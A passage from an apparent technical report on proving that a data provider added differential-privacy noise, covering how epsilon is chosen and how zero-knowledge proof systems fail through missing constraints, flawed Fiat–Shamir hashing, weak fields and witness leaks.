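More sensitive data doesn't always get a smaller ε, since the data on trafficking victims has a much larger ε than the data on people with a broadband connection. Desfontaines warns against ranking organisations by ε, because the units differ and it also matters who can see the raw data and how long the organisation keeps it. Apple's ε of 16, for instance, applies to noise added on the device, before Apple removes identifiers and mixes the reports.

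The list also includes several US Census Bureau products, but these no longer reflect current policy. As quoted in Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, a Commerce Department order of June 4, 2026 forbids adding noise to any statistical product of the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must publish broader categories instead, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. In *An American privacy emergency*, Dwork (2026) expects fewer or less useful statistics, weaker privacy protection, or both. In *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, Wang (2026) reports that less new data may be available for drawing voting districts.

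NIST's draft calls an ε of 1 or less a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases, and it lists large values as a "privacy hazard". Many deployments use values up to 20, and experiments have shown that the larger ones protect people only some of the time. Near and Darais left open how to choose ε. They hoped a future standard would let independent experts certify differentially private systems, so that people without training could rely on the certificate.

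Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) published the final version of NIST's guidelines for evaluating differential privacy in March. According to Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by a privacy software company, the guidelines warn that epsilon values above 10 may not protect people, especially those with unusual records. They recommend protecting all of a user's data as the safest default and encourage organisations to publish their settings. When NIST released the guidelines, Howarth said, "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness." The guidelines set no limit that a verifier could enforce.

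Experts also disagree about the limit. Those interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) named common values from 0.001 to 20. Five considered values of 4 or less common or ideal, one accepted up to 20 for data with many variables, and another said anything above 10 is "basically no privacy". *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making artificial datasets, describes the guarantee as strong for values up to 1 and reasonable for values up to 10. Above 10, it calls the guarantee "vacuous" on its own.

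Medical models often fall in that last range. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a system in which hospitals train a model together, with ε ≈ 13.4. With ε below 1, the model's predictions would typically be no better than chance. According to the paper, an ε of 10 to 15 is enough to stop a server from reconstructing patients' exact records, which is a narrower goal than hiding who is in the data. At 13.4, the formal limit allows an attacker to go from 1% to more than 99.9% certain of something about a patient. Actual attacks might achieve far less, but a proof that ε = 13.4 is no reason to expect that.

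Organisations have had little to compare their choices with. OpenDP, a project that develops differential privacy software, launched a public registry of deployments in September 2025 and says on the site that there are few guidelines for using the method. *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) cites a survey that found at least 42 deployments in papers and blog posts. In *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) describe a prototype registry of 21 deployments, which they tested with 16 practitioners. Participants rated deployments more highly when the organisation had disclosed more details. Some worried that popular but poor settings would become the standard, and that an organisation adding its own entry might attract regulators' attention.

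NIST (2025) has proposed hosting such a registry and took comments on the plan until December 2025. Slides by Howarth gave August 2026 as the approximate launch date. An entry could help a verifier see that a provider's ε is unusually high, but only if someone submits accurate information.

A hospital group can choose ε by starting from the harm it wants to prevent, rather than copying the values other people usually choose. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) proposes that an organisation first decide how certain an attacker may become about someone's sensitive information, then convert that limit into ε. Suppose the group decides that an attacker who starts at even odds must not become more than 60% certain that a woman is in the data. That allows the odds to rise from 1 to 1.5, so ε can be at most ln 1.5, or about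 0.41. The group can write this number into its contract, together with the unit of privacy and the total budget, and reject any proof that uses other values.

The limit has to cover everything the provider releases about her. If she can have up to five records, and the provider publishes a new count every month for a year, each count gets an ε of 0.034 for all five records together, which requires Laplace noise of scale 148. That noise would change a count by more than 450 only about 5% of the time, which is acceptable for a count of 40,000, but it would make a count of 130 useless.

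## How can the proof system itself fail?

A proof of noise is only as reliable as the software that makes and checks it. If that software can accept false claims, the provider can skip the noise and still produce a proof that passes verification. If it leaks the witness (the secret values behind the proof, including the noise), anyone who reads the proof may be able to subtract the noise.

### Missing constraints

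A zkVM's circuit checks division much as a model's circuit checks rounding. To divide a by b, the provider supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the circuit checks that a = q · b + r and that r is smaller than b. No remainder can pass the second check when b is 0, so the designer has to turn that check off for this case and add a special rule. The RISC-V standard requires that dividing an unsigned number by 0 give 4,294,967,295, the largest 32-bit number.

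If the designer forgets the special rule for division by zero, a program that computes the average age in an empty group of patients divides 0 by 0, and the equation 0 = q · 0 + 0 holds for every q. The provider can then report an average of 40 or 7,000 with a valid proof. If the program uses the result to decide what to do next, the provider may also be able to influence later steps, including the one that adds the noise.

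Ordinary tests miss this bug because honest software always fills in the correct value, which the circuit accepts. According to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026), such gaps cluster in corner cases like division by zero, which random testing almost never reaches. The paper derives 60 rules that the circuits of six leading zkVMs must all enforce. The tool in *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) looks for two different results that satisfy the same constraints. In the paper's small example, a step with the correct result 4 also accepts 7.

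Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, collected 70 real bugs in circuits written in Circom, a language for hand-written circuits, and ran six automatic tools on the faulty pieces:

| Cause of the bug | Bugs | Found by at least one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Missing limits on inputs | 22 | 10 |
| Constraints that don't match the intended logic | 18 | 9 |
| Unsafe reuse of a circuit part | 10 | 4 |
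| Values computed but never constrained | 6 | 6 |
| Flawed circuit design | 6 | 0 |
| Mistakes with field arithmetic | 4 | 2 |
| Misread specifications and other errors | 4 | 1 |

The tools found 32 of the 70 bugs. When run on whole projects, they found only 11 of the 56 that still compiled. The bugs came from audits and public disclosures, so the table shows which mistakes people make, but not how many deployed circuits contain one.

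### Flaws in working systems

Researchers have found such flaws in widely used zkVMs. In *Arguzz*, Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025) ran programs with known results on six zkVMs and deliberately disturbed the runs to test whether the circuits detected the changes. They found eleven bugs in three of the systems. One bug in RISC Zero earned a $50,000 bounty, although auditors had already reviewed the software.

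According to HackenProof's *Circuit Breaker*, Hochrainer found a missing constraint in RISC Zero versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2, and developers who built on those versions could do nothing to protect themselves. RISC Zero fixed it in version 2.1.0 and disabled the affected verifiers on blockchains. L2BEAT, a site that tracks blockchain systems, dates the fix to June 2025. Repetto and colleagues built their noise proofs on RISC Zero, so a provider that could use a faulty version might forge them.

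Version 3 of SP1, another zkVM, had several flaws. Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* reports that the verifier didn't properly check a list of proof components and didn't always enforce a flag meant to show that the run had finished. SP1 inherited another flaw from Plonky3, a library it builds on. In April 2026, Vulners, a site that collects security advisories, listed a new flaw in the part of SP1 versions 6.0.0 to 6.0.2 that combines partial proofs.

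Zcash is a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide payments. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby report in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that a missing constraint had allowed unlimited counterfeiting in one part of the system since May 2022. OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026) identifies it as a missing copy constraint, a rule that forces two places in a circuit to hold the same value. Hornby found the flaw on May 29, 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, released the day before, and developers fixed it within days. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby think earlier exploitation unlikely, but because the system hides payments, cryptography alone can't show whether it happened.

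If someone discovered a flaw in the proof system after a provider had spent a year proving that it added noise to its counts, the verifier might have no way to tell which counts had noise, because a forged proof can look like a genuine one.

Similar risks exist in EZKL and zkml, compilers that turn a trained model into a circuit. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) points out that a provider can choose any value for a step the compiler leaves unconstrained. The compilers therefore add many checks that keep numbers within bounds. Some are redundant and slow the proof down, but removing a necessary one would let false results through. The security firm Trail of Bits spent 11 weeks reviewing EZKL in 2025.

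### When the hash leaves something out

A provider that can predict the random challenges can forge a proof even when the circuit is correct. If the software leaves a number out of the Fiat–Shamir hash, the challenge doesn't depend on that number, so the provider can compute the challenge first and then choose the number to make the verifier's final equation balance.

*Unfaithful Claims* (2026), by the security firm OtterSec, describes this mistake in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. The firm could use it to prove false statements, such as that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample. All six teams fixed the problem between October 2025 and March 2026, usually by adding one or two lines of code that put the missing numbers into the hash.

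OtterSec gives several reasons why so many teams made the same mistake. Academic papers usually describe the interactive version of a protocol, leaving programmers to decide what to hash. In a large system, the developers of one part may assume that another part does the hashing. Hashing also takes time, which tempts developers to leave things out. A safer design automatically adds everything the provider sends to the hash, but the software must still add the public inputs separately. Binius64 used such a design but omitted the public inputs.

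The mistake can return after an audit. *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet's zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (Sun, 2026) describes how an AI system found it in stwo-cairo, the software that secures the Starknet blockchain. An outside firm had audited an earlier version that handled the number correctly, and researchers had verified some of the circuits in Lean, but a rewrite in June 2026 introduced the flaw. The AI system confirmed this by forging a proof, and Starknet's developers then fixed the software. Only a malicious or compromised authorised prover could have exploited the flaw, but in the hospital database case the prover is the cloud provider, whom the proof is meant to check.

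### When the hash itself is the problem

Security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir transform usually treat the hash as a random function. But a real hash is a short program, so a circuit can contain a copy of it. Cryptographers have long known of artificial protocols that become insecure for this reason.

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, showed that GKR, a popular protocol that checks a circuit layer by layer, can also accept a false result. Whatever hash the designers choose, someone can write a circuit for which this happens. Two circuits that compute the same function may differ in whether they are vulnerable, so security depends on how the circuit is written.

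This matters for VeriDP, which uses GKR-based proofs. The attack only works on a specially designed circuit, so it doesn't threaten a noise circuit that someone other than the provider has written or carefully reviewed. A reviewer can't reject every circuit that contains a hash, because VeriDP's circuit needs one to derive its noise seed.

*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extended the attack to systems that generate the circuit by running a program, including variants of the proof systems Spartan and Aurora. An attacker who controls the program can make the system accept a false claim. Fenzi also proved that the software can remove this weakness by computing the first challenge from the generated circuit instead of from the program.

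### How many tries does a forgery take?

Designers measure a proof system's security in bits. With 128 bits, a forger needs about 2¹²⁸ tries on average, which is far beyond any computer. The number of bits depends partly on the size of the finite field the proof system uses for its arithmetic.

In the sumcheck protocol, a provider with a false claim has to send a false polynomial. The verifier misses the error if that polynomial and the true one agree at the random point it picks. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so in a field with 2⁶¹ elements, the chance of agreement is at most 3 in 2⁶¹ per round. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, so the total chance of missing the error is at most 90 in 2⁶¹, or about 2⁻⁵⁴·⁵.

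A cheating provider has about a 1 in 8 · 10¹⁷ chance of getting a lucky point that lets a false claim pass in a given round. This is safe if a live verifier sends the challenges, because the provider gets only one attempt. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, a hash generates the challenges, so the provider can retry a single round in private until it gets a lucky point. That takes about 8 · 10¹⁷ hashes on average, which a thousand graphics processors computing ten billion hashes a second each would finish in less than a day. With a 255-bit field, the same search would be infeasible.

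Abdolmaleki and colleagues contradict themselves about which field VeriDP uses. They first say that their experiments use a 255-bit field with about 128-bit security. But when they describe the software, they list a 61-bit field as the standard choice and a 256-bit field as an option, and warn that the smaller field may not be secure enough for every use. The timing tables don't specify which field was used.

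VeriDP's proving times may therefore come from a version that a determined provider could cheat. Arithmetic in a 255-bit field takes several times as long, so a secure version might be much slower. Designers can often do most of the arithmetic in a small, fast field and draw the challenges from a larger one, but the VeriDP paper doesn't mention doing this.

### Disproved assumptions behind hash-based proofs

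Many zkVMs, including RISC Zero, rely on hashes instead of elliptic curves. The provider encodes its table of values with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy, and commits to the result. The verifier then checks random positions. An invalid table differs from every valid encoding in many places, so a few hundred checks will almost certainly find one.

The number of checks the verifier needs depends on how much a table must differ from every valid one before the test is set to catch it. Suppose the encoding doubles the length of the data. The strongest proven results allow this threshold to be at most about 29% of positions. A single check then misses the problem about 71% of the time, so the verifier needs about 256 checks for 128 bits of security. Many designers assumed that they could set the threshold at nearly half of the positions, in which case a single check would miss the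 problem about half the time and 128 checks would give the same security.

In November 2025, several groups of researchers disproved the strongest form of the assumption. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) refuted conjectures behind four widely used checking methods, FRI, DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR. According to *Proximity Gaps* (Mohnblatt, 2025), the most aggressive settings are now known to be unsafe, while a large range between those and the proven settings remains undecided. Moving to proven settings roughly doubles the proof size and checking time but barely affects proving time. Moving to the nearest settings that nobody has ruled out adds only 2–3%.

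The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, has asked zkVM teams to prove their security levels. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* reports targets of 100 bits by the end of May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of the year. According to the foundation's *better codes challenge* (August 2026), deployed systems still reach their full 128 bits only if the remaining conjectures hold. A review by Ligero (2025) found that Longfellow, a zero-knowledge system from Google, relies on none of these conjectures and that its settings target more than 115 bits.

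For a hospital, these gaps matter less than the bugs. Even at 100 bits of security, the thousand graphics processors above would need about four billion years to forge a proof, but a missing constraint can let a provider forge one with an ordinary computer.

### Proofs that don't hide the witness

Some systems labeled "ZK" produce short proofs that aren't zero-knowledge. Kolozyan and colleagues note that people use the term whether or not the proofs are zero-knowledge, and Cryptography Engineering's *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) calls this usage inaccurate. Many blockchain applications need only a short proof because their data is public, but a proof of privacy noise also has to hide the data.

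A small leak can let a reader remove the noise. Suppose the true count is 412, the noise is 7 and the published answer is 419. A proof that isn't zero-knowledge might reveal a combination of hidden values, such as 3 times the count plus 5 times the noise, which is 1,271. Subtracting 3 · 419 = 1,257 leaves 14, which is twice the noise, so the noise is 7 and the count is 412. In a real proof, each revealed number mixes many more hidden values, but the proof reveals many such numbers.

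A user can't detect a leak by checking the proof, since soundness and secrecy are separate properties. The user needs to check that the project's documentation clearly states that its proofs are zero-knowledge, and that the provider used the setting that makes them zero-knowledge. Testing tools offer little help. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* does not cover leaks, and the formal verification work that Kolozyan and colleagues reviewed concentrates on correctness.

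A zero-knowledge proof can leak the size of the noise through the work needed to make it. One way to draw noise is to toss coins until the first head and use the number of tails, with a random sign. With this method, noise of 7 takes more processor cycles than noise of 1. If the proof's size or the response time reveals that there were 7 tails, anyone who sees a published answer of 419 can work out that the true count is 412 or 426. Programs that always run for the same number of steps, such as those of Repetto and colleagues, avoid this leak.

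Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge earlier timing attacks on differential privacy software, and argue that fixed-point arithmetic inside the circuit removes hidden rounding errors. But they allow the provider to train the model in ordinary floating-point software outside the circuit, and the proof doesn't cover that software's running time.

### Is it the promised program?

A verifier also needs to know which program the proof covers. If an identifier such as RISC Zero's image ID comes only from the provider, it shows that the same program ran each time, but not that the program adds noise. A user can check this in four steps:

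1. Read the program's source code, or rely on an independent auditor who has read it.
2. Compile it with the same versions of the compiler and libraries that the provider used.
3. Compute the identifier and compare it with the one the proof covers.
4. Check the proof with an up-to-date verifier from a source other than the provider.

The comparison works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source code always compiles to the same bytes. Otherwise, a file path or date embedded in the compiled program could change the identifier and make an honest provider appear to have cheated. The last step matters because an old verifier may still accept proofs that exploit a flaw its developers have since fixed.

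The proof system can also fail if its verifier is misconfigured. Rekt's *Default Settings* describes how attackers exploited this kind of error in 2026 at FoomCash, a cryptocurrency project.

Even the right program may contain a bug. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* describes a flaw in a library for programs that run on the OpenVM zkVM. The flaw let a malicious provider forge a kind of equation that some digital signatures depend on. The zkVM worked correctly and proved that the flawed code had run. If a noise program used such a library to check a hospital's signature on its records, the provider could have substituted its own records. OpenVM's developers fixed the library in version 1.6.0.

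Researchers are using proof checkers such as Lean to show that circuits have no missing constraints. For a zkVM, they prove that any values satisfying the constraints correspond to a correct run under the RISC-V standard. Kolozyan and colleagues found many such proofs for individual parts of zkVMs, but no zkVM verified from end to end. OpenVM's proofs, for example, assume that the method connecting its circuits is sound. A proof may also rely on an unverified tool to copy the circuit into Lean, or its theorem may not state what readers think it does. Each proof applies to only one version of the code, so RISC Zero reruns some of its automatic checks whenever the code changes.

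A noise circuit is much smaller than a zkVM, so it is a good candidate for formal verification. As with SampCert's programs, someone could prove in Lean that a circuit like Sun and He's accepts only noise computed from the agreed random bits. The underlying proof system and its verifier would still need separate checks.
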